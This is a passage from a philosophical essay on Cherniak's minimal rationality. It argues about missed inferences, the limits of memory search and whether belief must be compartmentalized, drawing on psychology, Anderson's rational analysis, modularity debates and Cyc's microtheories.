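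Unlike Smith's accident, this lapse lasted for years and affected many experts, so haste or one person's odd habits cannot explain it. But it is a less clear example of a missed inference than the cases of Jones and Smith, whose beliefs plainly implied what they overlooked. The microbiologists overlooked a hypothesis worth testing. The two facts did not imply that an antibacterial substance existed, because a mold could also clear a spot by using up the nutrients.

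### Whether Smith had both beliefs

Someone might deny that Smith had both beliefs when he lit the match. Perhaps he thought of it only as a source of light and had no opinion about whether it could ignite anything. In that case, he wouldn't have missed an inference, because he lacked one of the premises.

Cherniak replies that this explanation is ad hoc unless it also applies to other lapses, and that applying it generally has strange results. People often act against a belief through forgetfulness and act on it again soon afterwards. Suppose Smith lights a bonfire in the morning, looks into the tank at noon and lights a stove in the evening. The explanation implies that he believed in the morning that matches ignite things, lost the belief by noon and regained it by evening, without learning anything new. Such a person would constantly change their mind for no reason. A simpler explanation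 is that Smith had one lasting belief and failed to recall it at noon.

Cherniak suspects the denial is tempting mainly because philosophers assume ideal rationality. On that assumption, if Smith believed the match had a flame, he would have to conclude that he was in danger. But Smith, like everyone else, falls short of the ideal. Cherniak finds a similar mistake in Quine's principle of charity, on which a correct interpretation of people's words must not attribute contradictions to them. With the memory model, an interpreter can say that someone holds contradictory beliefs but has not considered them together.

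The objection about constant changes of mind works against beliefs that come and go at random, but it is weaker if the changes follow a pattern. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) discusses the proposal that people store knowledge rather than beliefs, and judge how likely something is when they need to, using whatever knowledge comes to mind. Their answers can then vary between occasions without any conscious change of mind. On this view, Smith had the relevant knowledge at noon but did not use it to form the belief.

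This proposal relies on much the same facts about recall as Cherniak's, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call the stored item a belief. Theories of fragmented belief instead explain Smith's behavior by several belief states that guide him in different situations. Both alternatives predict orderly changes in his behavior, so neither makes it a coincidence.

### Two standards of rationality

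Cherniak concludes that minimal rationality requires more of active beliefs than of stored ones. Nobody finds it strange that Jones believes a = b and b = c without concluding that a = c, so long as he is not considering both. But if someone reminded him of both proofs and he still said he could not see that a = c, people would normally suspect that he was being insincere, or that he had not understood the question and so did not really have both equations in mind.

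This way of judging could become circular. If observers decided that the beliefs were not active whenever someone missed an obvious inference, nothing could count as failing the stricter standard. But Cherniak says only that observers generally reconsider whether the beliefs were active. There can also be independent evidence of what a person has in mind, such as Jones having just read both equations aloud.

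Cherniak thinks that any agent with this kind of memory must meet a stricter standard for its active beliefs than for its beliefs as a whole. Stored beliefs do not interact, so as the agent acquires more of them, contradictions build up in long-term memory and useful inferences go unmade. The agent can correct these failures only by reasoning about beliefs in active memory. If its reasoning there met only the minimum required of its beliefs as a whole, it would not make up for the failures in long-term memory. The whole would then fall below the minimum, and the agent would not count as having beliefs. By contrast, the capacity of six chunks is just a fact about human beings, and it could have been twelve.

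The argument is plausible for an agent whose stored beliefs are inert. But an agent that compared and revised its stored beliefs in the background could correct some mistakes without bringing those beliefs into active memory. The argument also does not establish how much better the agent must do in active memory, or which inferences it must make there.

The stricter standard helps with an objection to minimal rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Appiah doubted whether such permissive conditions could characterize an agent. For example, someone who removed a few contradictions, but only on Tuesdays, would meet the minimal consistency condition as Cherniak words it. This person would fail the additional requirement on active beliefs, because on the other six days they would leave contradictions in place even while thinking about them.

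### The Socratic effect

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can become more consistent just by stating their beliefs. He called this the Socratic effect, after Socrates' habit of questioning people until they noticed they had contradicted themselves. As Wyer and Albarracin explain, McGuire reasoned that people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs because they have not thought about them together. If people answer questions about logically related beliefs close together, they should notice any conflict and change at least one of the beliefs.

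To measure consistency, Robert Wyer and colleagues asked people how likely they thought various statements were and compared the answers with a rule from probability theory. For a possible cause A and a conclusion C, the rule is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to heavy rain this week, 0.9 to the dam breaking if it rains heavily, and 0.1 to the dam breaking if it doesn't. They should then put the overall probability of the dam breaking at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they say 0.3, their answers are inconsistent by 0.44.

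Rosen and Wyer (1972) asked the same people questions of this kind in two sessions a week apart. The answers were more consistent in the second session, as McGuire had predicted. Henninger and Wyer (1976) found that consistency improved only when people had rated the conclusion before the premises in the first session. When people rated the premises first, their answers were highly consistent from the start and did not improve.

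The effect of question order supports Cherniak's explanation. People who had just considered the premises could immediately fit their answer about the conclusion to them, while those who had already answered about the conclusion corrected their answer only when they answered again a week later. Practice with the questionnaire does not explain why the order mattered in the first session, though it might explain some of the improvement between sessions.

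The effect also seems to occur outside the laboratory. In *Is there a "Socratic Effect" in Nonexperimental Panel Studies?*, Jagodzinski, Kühnel and Schmidt (1987) analyzed repeated surveys of attitudes toward guest workers in West Germany and largely confirmed their hypotheses about the effect. However, two statistical models fitted the answers equally well, so it remained unclear what was producing the effect.

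Cherniak criticizes McGuire and other psychologists for treating the need for consistency as an ordinary hypothesis that experiments could refute, when some consistency is a condition of having beliefs. He also considers the Socratic effect more than a fact about human psychology. That is hard to accept for the effect as psychologists measure it, because Wyer and Albarracin report that Norenzayan and Kim (2000) later found it among Western participants but not among Asian ones, who obviously had beliefs too. Cherniak can still hold that every believer must correct some contradictions that come to mind. Bringing probability estimates closer to a formula over a week is a more specific habit, and people can evidently have beliefs without it.

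### A formal model of missed conclusions

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) drops economists' usual assumption that people immediately see everything that follows from their information. Its agents have unlimited long-term knowledge but can load only a few items into working memory at once. Each item rules out some possibilities. An agent can deduce a conclusion in one step if the conclusion is true in every possibility the loaded items leave open.

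Their main example is Mr. Stitch, who is choosing between two suits. The first scores 10 for quality and 3 for fit, and the second scores 2 and 8. He cares equally about quality and fit, so he should prefer the first suit, by 13 points to 10. He knows all four scores from the start. With room for four items in working memory, he can load them all and see the answer in one step. With room for two, he needs three steps:

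1. He loads the two quality scores and works out that the first suit is 8 points better.
2. He loads the two fit scores and works out that the first suit is 5 points worse.
3. He loads these two results and concludes that the first suit is better overall.

With room for only one item, he can never reach the answer, because he cannot combine the things he knows. More generally, Akerlof and colleagues prove that an agent with room for one item can learn only what a single item already contains. An agent that can load all its data at once can deduce every conclusion it has a concept for. Between these extremes, an agent may reach only some of the conclusions that follow from its information.

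Mr. Stitch's three-step method also requires him to have concepts for the differences in quality and fit, because without them he could not store the intermediate results. Suitable concepts can make up for a small working memory. In a 1973 experiment that Akerlof and colleagues cite, expert chess players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and could then place about 16 of its 20 pieces, compared with about 4 for novices. When the pieces were arranged at random, both groups placed only about 3. The experts recognized familiar configurations and could remember each as a single item.

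In another version of the model, agents also jump to conclusions that their active information makes likely but does not prove. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, and Mr. Stitch has room for two items and no concepts for the differences between scores. If he thinks only about quality, the first suit would be at least as good overall in 99 of the 100 possible combinations of fit scores. If he thinks only about fit, the second suit would be at least as good overall in 90 of the 100 combinations of quality scores. If each is enough evidence for him, he could choose either suit, depending on which pair of scores he considers.

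The model confirms that an agent can have all the information it needs and still miss a conclusion, but it does not explain Jones's and Smith's mistakes. Its agents can load anything they know without searching for it, so they miss conclusions only because they lack working memory or suitable concepts. Jones and Smith have the concepts they need, and each has to combine only two beliefs, which would fit easily into a memory of four chunks. Their difficulty is finding the right two among everything they have stored.

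## The argument from memory search to compartments

Jones and Smith failed to find the right beliefs among all those they had stored. People usually succeed at this, which David Hume found remarkable. A general word such as "triangle" applies to far more things than anyone could picture, so a person who hears it thinks of only one or two examples. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume imagines someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and then says that all triangles have equal angles. Triangles with unequal angles immediately come to mind and refute the claim. Hume could not explain how ideas come to mind just when a person needs them, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

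Cherniak wants an explanation without magic. Hume treated timely recall as a surprising fact about human minds, but Cherniak argues that any creature with a small active memory and a large long-term memory must have some of this ability to have beliefs at all. The 1983 paper then argues from the need for timely recall to the need for compartments, in six steps:

1. Only beliefs in active memory can guide action.
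2. So an agent is rational enough to have beliefs only if it recalls relevant beliefs often enough.
3. Its long-term memory is too large for an exhaustive search in the time available.
4. A search of a randomly chosen part would find relevant beliefs too rarely.
5. So the agent needs a heuristic search, which uses the organization of its memory to decide where to look.
6. For that search to work, the memory must group together items that are likely to be relevant to one another. These groups are compartments.

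The first step comes from the two-part model of memory and shares its limits, since skills and habits seem to guide action without passing through a store that holds only a few items. Cherniak allows that beliefs could be active to different degrees, which would not undermine the argument as long as most stored beliefs have little influence at any given moment.

To support the second step, Cherniak imagines recall getting worse. If an agent never recalled anything, its supposed long-term beliefs would not affect what it did, and it would not have them. If it recalled beliefs at random, it might reason perfectly about whatever came up, but its actions would still be unrelated to its beliefs as a whole. Standing beside a gasoline tank, it would be as likely to think of a cousin's birthday as of fire. An agent must therefore recall its beliefs at least moderately well to have them, though Cherniak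 does not say how well. Smith can fail to recall what he needs on one occasion and still have beliefs, because he succeeds on many others.

### How large is too large?

Cherniak rules out exhaustive search mainly because people store a great deal and often have to act quickly. People also fail to recall things they know, which would be strange if they could look through everything. Someone with a perfect memory would have even more to search.

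Cherniak admits that a simple creature with a fast enough search might be able to search its whole memory. It would need more than a single belief, since nobody could believe only that 2 + 2 = 4, but a set of beliefs might be large enough to count as a mind and still small enough to search. The third step therefore applies to creatures like us rather than to every possible believer.

This claim is also much weaker than the one about checking consistency. The time for an exhaustive search grows only in proportion to the number of items, while a truth table doubles in size with each new proposition. Cherniak estimated that an adult's memory holds 2.3 million items. Searching them all would take 38 minutes at 1,000 items per second, which is far too long for someone holding a lit match, but only 2.3 seconds at a million items per second. So the third step depends on how fast the agent can examine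 items and how many it can examine at once.

If the agent examines 1,000 randomly chosen items per second for ten seconds, it will see 10,000 items, and its chance of finding any particular belief is about 1 in 230. Its chance of finding two particular beliefs, as Smith needed to, is about 1 in 53,000. This supports the fourth step, but only when few of the stored beliefs would help. If any one of 1,000 beliefs would do, the agent would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

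Organizing memory can improve these odds. Cherniak compares memory to a library, where readers find books through a catalog instead of walking past every shelf. If the 2.3 million items were in 1,000 labeled groups of 2,300, the agent could read all the labels in one second and search the most promising group in another 2.3 seconds. The search would take about three seconds instead of 38 minutes, but it would miss anything relevant in the other 999 groups.

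The right grouping depends partly on the agent. Suppose p and q together imply r. This gives an agent a reason to store p and q together only if it has a use for r. Contradictory beliefs are an exception. Every agent has to remove some of its contradictions, so it has some reason to store conflicting beliefs together, whatever its interests. Cherniak thinks natural selection gave humans part of their filing scheme, which may therefore suit hunter-gatherers better than us. People learn the rest from their culture and their own experience.

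### Where consistency comes in

Cherniak first brings up contradictions to illustrate what an exhaustive search would be like. The example is an agent that checks each new belief for consistency with every subset of its existing beliefs. The agent must retrieve all its beliefs from memory and also work out whether they can all be true together. Only the retrieval is a memory search. The result about 138 propositions concerns the consistency check and is not one of the argument's six steps.

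An agent can be able to search its memory without being able to check its beliefs for consistency, and the reverse is also possible. Cherniak's imaginary computer did not need to search its memory but still could not finish its consistency check, and a quick method of checking consistency would not help Smith think of gasoline.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, illustrates the difference with two hypothetical ways of checking a new belief. One is to search all existing beliefs for the new belief's explicit negation. Each comparison is trivial, but the agent has to consult too much information. The other is to pick a small random sample of beliefs and build a truth table for them. This needs little information, but the processing grows exponentially with sample size. Carruthers concludes that a workable mind has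 to limit both the information it consults and the processing it does. Cherniak's case for compartments depends only on the need to limit information.

Dividing memory brings contradictions back. Beliefs in different compartments are less likely to be active together, so the agent is less likely to notice when they conflict. Cherniak calls the contradictions and useful inferences that the agent misses the "major cost" of organizing memory by subject. The resulting behavior fits the social scientist Herbert Simon's 1947 description of human behavior as having a "mosaic character", with rational organization inside each segment but only weak connections between segments.

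### Choosing what to think about

A search also needs a starting point. Smith can't simply decide to recall that flames ignite gasoline, because to decide that, he would already have to be thinking of it. Cherniak treats this puzzle as one case of the wider problem of choosing what to inquire into. Inquiries take time, and an agent often can't know how valuable one is until finishing it.

Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before starting it, and considered too much curiosity less harmful than such a demand. Cherniak agrees that proof is impossible but thinks Kant overlooked the opposite danger. An agent that looked into things at random could spend its life collecting useless information. But people can often tell in advance that a topic is irrelevant to what they are doing.

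However, judging whether an inquiry is worthwhile is itself an inquiry, which could lead to the same endless regress as choosing inferences. Cherniak's solution is again that, as a result of natural selection, human beings make certain inquiries automatically.

This stops the regress but leaves evolution with a difficult problem to solve. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) raise a similar problem for three theories of how minds cope with limited resources, arguing that they make thinking manageable by shifting part of the burden to evolution, where the same difficulty returns. The number of possible filing schemes is enormous. Ten items can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. This would be a serious objection if Cherniak needed evolution to find the best scheme, but he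 needs only one that works much better than chance, and he explicitly does not claim that the human one is optimal.

Cherniak says little about how the automatic choice might work, but work on a related problem suggests one possibility. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if the mind consisted entirely of specialized systems, something would have to send each piece of information to the right one, and that something could not itself be specialized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes a reply by Clark Barrett. In Barrett's model, all the information goes into a shared workspace, and each specialized system responds only to items that fit its template, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. The model therefore needs no central dispatcher. Recall could work similarly if stored beliefs responded directly to whatever is in active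 memory.

### Memories that compare everything at once

Engineers have built memories of roughly this kind. In ordinary computer memory, the computer supplies a location and gets back whatever is stored there. In a content-addressable memory, the computer instead supplies a pattern, and circuits in the memory compare it with many stored entries at once and report which match, or which comes closest (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*). Such memories have been sold since the 1970s, and network equipment uses them to look up where to send data.

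If human memory works like this, the third step of the argument is doubtful, because an exhaustive search need not be slow. The idea is plausible, since most psychological and neural models of memory are content-addressable, according to *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025). The number of human beliefs does not rule out such a memory. Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, a mathematical model described in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), could have billions of storage locations, roughly a thousand times the number of items in Cherniak's estimate.

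One reply on Cherniak's behalf is that comparing everything at once requires circuitry for every stored entry, and every search uses energy in all of it. Manea and colleagues report that the standard chips take up so much space that their capacity is limited, and that larger arrays make it harder to tell a match from a mismatch. One of their main proposals for building bigger memories is hierarchical search, which narrows down where to look in stages. They also think the brain probably organizes memories into "nested subspaces" rather than searching everything. This is close to Cherniak's suggestion of putting groups inside larger groups. But their remark about the brain is brief and appears in a paper about hardware, so it is only modest evidence about human memory.

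A better reply is that matching a cue is different from being relevant. In the kind of memory that Gershman and colleagues describe, each item has a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is its content. The memory compares a query with every key and returns a weighted mixture of the values:

retrieved value = w₁ × value₁ + w₂ × value₂ + … + wₙ × valueₙ

The weights depend on how similar each key is to the query. One common rule, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights add up to one.

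Suppose Smith has only three stored beliefs and his query is that he needs light. "Matches give light" has a similarity score of 4, "flames ignite gasoline" scores 2, and "the dam is leaking" scores 0. The weights are then about 87 percent, 12 percent and 2 percent. The belief about gasoline could save his life, but it contributes little to what he retrieves, even though the memory compared his query with every item. If the smell of gasoline became part of the query and raised that belief's score to 6, its weight would be 88 percent.

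Smith can therefore make the same mistake without a slow search or separate files. He can overlook a relevant item only if it does not match the cue. Gershman and colleagues think human memory is limited mainly by retrieval rather than storage, and say there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose anything they store. This supports Cherniak's emphasis on recall, but suggests that the difficulty may come from lacking the right cue and from competition between similar items, rather than from the time needed to search them.

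The third step is therefore false for some possible agents and uncertain for humans. A weaker version still holds, namely that no agent with a large memory has a quick method that is sure to find every relevant belief. This implies that recall is fallible, but not that the agent leaves most of its memory unexamined.

### Recall without boundaries

The sixth step faces the different objection that an agent might use the organization of its memory without dividing it into groups. The psychologist John Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, describes what efficient recall would look like for any system that has to retrieve information, including a library. His approach, which he calls rational analysis, is to work out the best behavior from the system's goals, its environment and a few assumptions about the effort involved, and then compare it with what people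 do.

The best policy is to consider memories in order of how likely the agent is to need them, starting with the likeliest, and to stop when the next one is no longer worth the trouble. If p is the probability that the agent needs the next memory, it should stop when

p × (cost of missing a needed memory) < (1 − p) × (cost of retrieving a useless one)

For example, if missing a needed memory is 20 times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the agent should retrieve every memory that has at least a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of being needed.

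To estimate the probability, Anderson starts with how often and how recently the agent has used the memory. Data on library loans and computer files show that past use is a good guide to future use. The agent then adjusts the odds for each cue in its present situation:

odds that the memory is needed = odds from past use × effect of cue 1 × effect of cue 2 × …

The effect of a cue is how many times more often it is present when the agent needs the memory than when it doesn't. Multiplying the effects assumes that the cues are independent, which Anderson accepts only as an approximation.

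Suppose a woman knows that a bridge closes when the river is high, and that she needs this fact on 1 occasion in 1,000. Planning a drive multiplies the odds that she needs it by 10, and heavy rain multiplies them by 100. If she is planning a drive in heavy rain, the probability is about 50 percent, and she should recall the fact. If she is planning a drive in dry weather, the probability is about 1 percent, and she should not bother. The fact becomes easier or harder to recall by degrees as the cues change, without her having to file it under "travel" or "weather".

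Anderson's analysis also explains some failures of recall without assuming compartments. In experiments on the "fan effect", people learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later have to recognize them. The more facts they have learned about the lawyer, the longer they take. If they know n facts about the lawyer and are equally likely to need any of them, the probability that they need a particular one when they hear "lawyer" is only 1/n. Extra facts make each one harder to find, even though they are all about the same person and would presumably be in the same compartment.

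However, an agent might not be able to follow this policy. To rank 2.3 million memories by probability, it would seem to need a probability for each one, which would bring back the exhaustive search. Van Rooij and Kwisthout argue that explanations of this sort have to be computationally tractable, even those that claim only that people behave "as if" they were optimizing. Anderson deliberately leaves the mechanism open but mentions one candidate, spreading activation. In this model, concepts are linked in a network, and activation passes along the links from the concepts a person is thinking about. Items not closely linked to those concepts receive little or no activation, so the person doesn't have to calculate a probability for them.

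The links are a form of organization, so the fifth step still holds. The sixth is harder to defend, since a network can guide a search without being divided into separate groups. Cherniak describes long-term memory as a network of linked nodes and compares searching it to running a maze, which need not have separate rooms.

Anderson's work also gives some support to groups. He thinks people sort objects into categories because many objects come in distinct kinds with shared features, such as biological species. If so, beliefs about the same kind of thing will often be useful together, and a memory that follows patterns of need will tend to form clusters. But practical problems often involve several kinds of thing, as Smith's did, and then the useful beliefs are in different clusters.

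### The parallel with mental modules

A well-known argument about the structure of the mind is similar to Cherniak's in both form and weakness. It concerns modules, mental systems that each do a particular job. Fodor thought the most important feature of a module was encapsulation, meaning that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. For instance, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor restricted modules mainly to perception and language, but others have argued that the whole mind consists of them.

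Carruthers examines one argument for this view that draws on Cherniak's 138 propositions. Mental processes must finish in a reasonable time. A process that could consult any belief would need instructions for dealing with every one, and would be too slow. So the mind must consist of systems that can each access only a limited body of information.

The objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Samuels, is that tractability rules out exhaustive search but not unlimited access, because a system can have access to everything without using everything.

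Carruthers gives an example from research on simple rules for making decisions. Someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. Following a rule called "take the best", they first check whatever they think is the best sign of a city's size, such as having a football team in the top division. If only one city has such a team, they choose that one and stop. Otherwise they move to the next best sign. They use very few beliefs, but those could be about anything. A person who thought crime rates were the best sign would check those instead.

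Carruthers also sketches a decision-making system that could search a whole memory without dividing it by subject. Suppose its strongest desire is to stay dry. It looks for beliefs of the form "if I do such and such, I will stay dry", and finds "if I go indoors, I will stay dry". If it can go indoors, it does. If the door is locked, it looks for beliefs of the form "if I do such and such, I can get indoors". It gives up after considering a fixed number of beliefs or running out of time. If the memory is content-addressable, the system can find these beliefs by their form, whatever their subject.

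Carruthers accepts that such cases defeat the argument for encapsulation as philosophers usually understand it, in which a system can never use information outside a fixed set. He calls this narrow-scope encapsulation and proposes a weaker kind, wide-scope encapsulation, in which a system can use any information but only a little of it in the time available. Limited time supports only the weaker kind. According to the encyclopedia, calling it encapsulation is somewhat misleading, because such a system counts as unencapsulated in Fodor's sense.

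Limited information also does not imply separate systems. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, argues that the main arguments for a fully modular mind give no reason to prefer it to what he calls the Library Model of Cognition. In this kind of model, a few all-purpose systems would draw on a library of specialized programs.

Carruthers insists that modularity is a claim about processing, not storage, while Cherniak's compartments are divisions of stored beliefs. The objection still applies. An agent with too little time for an exhaustive search must limit how many beliefs it examines, but it doesn't follow that any particular beliefs must be inaccessible. The agent could choose from all its beliefs each time, just as the visitor with time for three books could choose from the whole collection.

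Jones can think of both equations if someone reminds him, and Cherniak does not claim that any beliefs are out of reach. In *Framing the web*, Stephens (2014) starts from Cherniak's finitary predicament but argues for a mind built from encapsulated modules. This view has much more serious consequences, since some beliefs are essentially impossible to revise and some inconsistencies impossible to repair. Stephens supports it with research on delusions and distorted memories. Even if the modular view explains those conditions well, limited search time alone does not justify it.

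Fodor had reason to doubt that ordinary beliefs could be divided so sharply, because he thought anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to anything else. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy". If so, no way of dividing beliefs could keep each one with all the others that might bear on it. Cherniak can accept this, because he expects searches to miss useful beliefs and turn up useless ones.

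### Two readings of "compartment"

How much of the argument remains sound after these objections depends on what a compartment is. On a weak reading, it is a pattern in recall: an agent tends to think of certain beliefs together and apart from the rest. On a strong reading, it is a separate, bounded part of memory, and an agent that searches one part does not examine the others.

Cherniak's definition favors the weak reading. Two items are in different compartments if the agent tends not to recall them together. One memory can be more compartmentalized than another because it has more compartments, or because its compartments are less "permeable", meaning the agent is less likely to recall items from different compartments together. A memory is uncompartmentalized only if the agent is equally likely to recall any belief alongside any other. Cherniak also allows that there might be "other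 satisfactory ways of solving Hume's problem".

On this reading, the conclusion is secure, but most of the argument is unnecessary. An agent that could search its whole memory instantly and always find exactly what it needed would still hold only a few items in active memory, and it would fill those places with relevant beliefs. It would therefore recall some beliefs together often and others together hardly ever, which already counts as some compartmentalization. The first two steps are enough to establish this, without assuming that searching takes time or effort. Content-addressable memory and Anderson's graded recall do not undermine the conclusion either, because both produce uneven patterns of recall.

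Because searching memory takes effort and can fail, an agent may not think of two conflicting beliefs together even when the conflict matters to what it is doing, as an agent with perfect recall would. It is especially likely to miss contradictions between beliefs that have few cues in common, so those contradictions should last longest. This prediction doesn't require any boundaries in memory.

Even the weak reading requires slightly more than uneven recall, because it requires beliefs to fall into groups. Suppose a truck driver's beliefs about each town on a long road often bring to mind beliefs about the next town, but rarely about towns further away. By Cherniak's definition, beliefs about the first and third towns are in different compartments, but there is no good place to draw a line between them, because the driver often thinks of the second town with each of the others. Memory will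 form distinct groups only if the agent's needs do, and Anderson's account of categories suggests they often will.

On the strong reading, the argument establishes much less. Separate compartments are a good solution for an agent that has to examine items a few at a time and can usually guess which part of its memory to try. Libraries use something similar, and it may be the way to build a very large content-addressable memory with the fewest resources. But the argument does not rule out alternatives such as spreading activation, matching by content and quick searches with a stopping rule. Cherniak's claim that the organization of long-term memory into separately activated subsets "could not be otherwise" is therefore too strong if it means subsets with boundaries. The need for efficient recall does not settle whether human memory has such boundaries, which is a question for psychology.

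## How much division is too much, and whether the contradictions are rational

A memory can be more or less divided even if it has no sharp boundaries. It is more divided when it has more compartments or when they are less permeable. Cherniak thinks that an agent whose memory is divided too little or too much would not be rational enough to have beliefs.

Suppose a nurse tells patients that nobody should drive after a night without sleep, but sees no problem with driving home after a night shift. If the drive home reminds the nurse of the advice one time in ten, the nurse has an 88 percent chance of thinking of the two together at least once in twenty shifts. If the drive is a reminder only one time in a thousand, the chance is 2 percent. The beliefs are divided in the same way in both cases, but the contradiction is likely to last much longer when the compartments are less permeable.

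### The size of a compartment

Suppose an agent has 10,000 beliefs and takes 50 milliseconds to examine each one. Searching its whole memory takes 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. If it divides its beliefs into 100 compartments of 100 and searches only one, the search takes 5 seconds.

The 10,000 beliefs form 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Each compartment contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the hundred compartments together contain 495,000, or about 1 percent of the total. If the agent compared only beliefs in the same compartment, it would never compare the other 99 percent. Larger groups of beliefs are even less likely to share a compartment. If the agent filed its beliefs at random, the chance that three particular beliefs, such as the three about the dam, ended up together would be about 1 in 10,000.

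Most of the lost comparisons would have been useless, since nobody needs to compare a belief about gasoline with one about a cousin's birthday. How many useful comparisons are lost depends on how well the agent files its beliefs. Suppose 1,000 of the pairs are contradictory. Random filing would put about 10 of those pairs in the same compartment, while filing by subject might put 900 together, leaving only 100 apart.

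Smaller compartments take less time to search, but the agent is more likely to look in the wrong one. The chances of choosing correctly in this table are invented too:

| Compartments | Beliefs in each | Time to search one | Chance of choosing the right one | Pairs that share a compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 95% | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5 seconds | 80% | 1% |
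| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 seconds | 40% | 0.09% |

An agent with very small compartments could make up for some wrong choices by searching several of them. In five seconds it could search ten compartments of 10 instead of one compartment of 100. But choosing takes time as well. If the agent has to read a label for every compartment, at 50 milliseconds a label, then with k compartments it needs

time = 0.05 × (k + 10,000 ÷ k) seconds

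This comes to 50.5 seconds for 10 compartments, 10 seconds for 100, and 50.5 seconds again for 1,000. The quickest arrangement has 100 compartments, the square root of the number of beliefs.

Cherniak points out that an agent can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by putting compartments inside larger ones. If the memory had ten large groups, each with ten smaller groups, each with ten compartments of ten beliefs, the agent would read 30 labels and 10 beliefs in two seconds. But it would have to choose correctly three times in a row. If it were right 90 percent of the time at each step, it would reach the right compartment 73 percent of the time.

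### Four ways to fail

Cherniak describes four kinds of memory that would not support a rational agent. One has no compartments, so the agent's small active memory would nearly always contain beliefs unrelated to each other or to what it was doing.

Another agent has many small compartments with almost nothing passing between them. Someone living below the dam might file the rain under weather and the danger to the dam under local buildings, never connect the two, and so never flee. If this kept the agent from making most useful inferences and from noticing most contradictions, its supposed belief set would be a collection of unrelated pieces.

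A memory with a few large, sealed compartments fails differently. Suppose one set of 6,000 beliefs guides someone at work and another set of 6,000 guides them at home, with 2,000 beliefs in both. If each set contains very few contradictions but there are hundreds between the two sets, observers may feel they are dealing with two persons. Cherniak allows the sets to overlap considerably, as long as each has far fewer contradictions and missed inferences than the two combined.

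This failure is strange because each set might be more coherent than an ordinary person's beliefs, and either might qualify as the belief set of a rational agent. The mistake would be to attribute all 10,000 beliefs to one agent. Cherniak does not say how large the difference between the sets has to be, but most people who think differently at work and at home fall far short of it.

The remaining failure comes from grouping the wrong beliefs together in memory. An agent that filed its beliefs alphabetically would store those about gasoline next to those about geese and geometry. It could have as many compartments as a sensible agent, and they could be just as permeable, but it would rarely recall beliefs that were useful together. The amount of division therefore does not determine whether an agent is rational enough.

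Cherniak concludes that an agent with a small active memory that cannot practically search everything it remembers needs "moderate" compartmentalization. He gives no figure, and the right amount depends partly on search speed. The four failures rule out the extremes but leave a wide range of ways to organize memory in between.

### An engineering case

The builders of Cyc had to make similar choices. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical sentences a computer could reason with. At first all the sentences belonged to a single collection. *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) reports that fitting every fact and rule into this "flat" world became increasingly difficult. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, its builders divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts,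 according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023).

*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) describes a knowledge base derived from a public version of Cyc, with over 700,000 facts in 1,300 contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory is supposed to be logically consistent, but two of them can contradict each other, as when they contain incompatible models of physics. Every question is asked within a microtheory, and the program uses only the facts in that microtheory and in the more general ones it inherits from. This keeps contradictory facts apart and saves work, because the program does not have to try every rule it has.

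Lenat found the problems that Cherniak's argument predicts. Cyc might contain "if P then Q" in one context and P in another, but fail to conclude Q because one or both could not be brought into the context where someone asked about Q. Another problem resembled Cherniak's division of memory along the wrong lines. If someone entered a fact in the wrong context, Cyc gave wrong answers or failed to use the fact. Choosing the right context for each fact was slow and distracting, but people who ignored the contexts ended up with a few enormous ones. Lenat wanted medium-sized contexts because large ones filled up with irrelevant material and small ones required constant copying of facts between them.

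In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compares Cyc's contexts to the plates in a suit of armor, each small and rigid but joined so that the whole is flexible. Cyc's builders accepted that it would miss some valid conclusions in return for speed and a more expressive language. For decades they kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but they turned it off after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat and Marcus report that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

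Cyc is good evidence that a large store of knowledge benefits from division and that division leads to missed inferences. It is weaker evidence that an agent should tolerate contradictions, because many of the contradictions between its contexts are only apparent. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer in its real-world context that there are none. Each answer is right under the assumptions of its context. When Cyc moves a sentence to a context that does not share those assumptions, it is supposed to add them to the sentence. Lenat's example is a cult's belief that a spaceship was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In a context for newspaper editorials, this would become "if the cult is right, a spaceship is hiding behind the comet". The nurse's beliefs about driving do not rest on different assumptions in this way. Both are about the same world, so at least one of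 them is false.

Contexts can be inconsistent as a whole even when each is consistent on its own and with every other context, as with the three beliefs about the dam. *Contextuality in distributed systems* (2022) draws a similar distinction for systems with many parts running at once. Checking that every two parts agree about what they share is straightforward, but checking that all the parts fit into a single description takes a great deal of computation.

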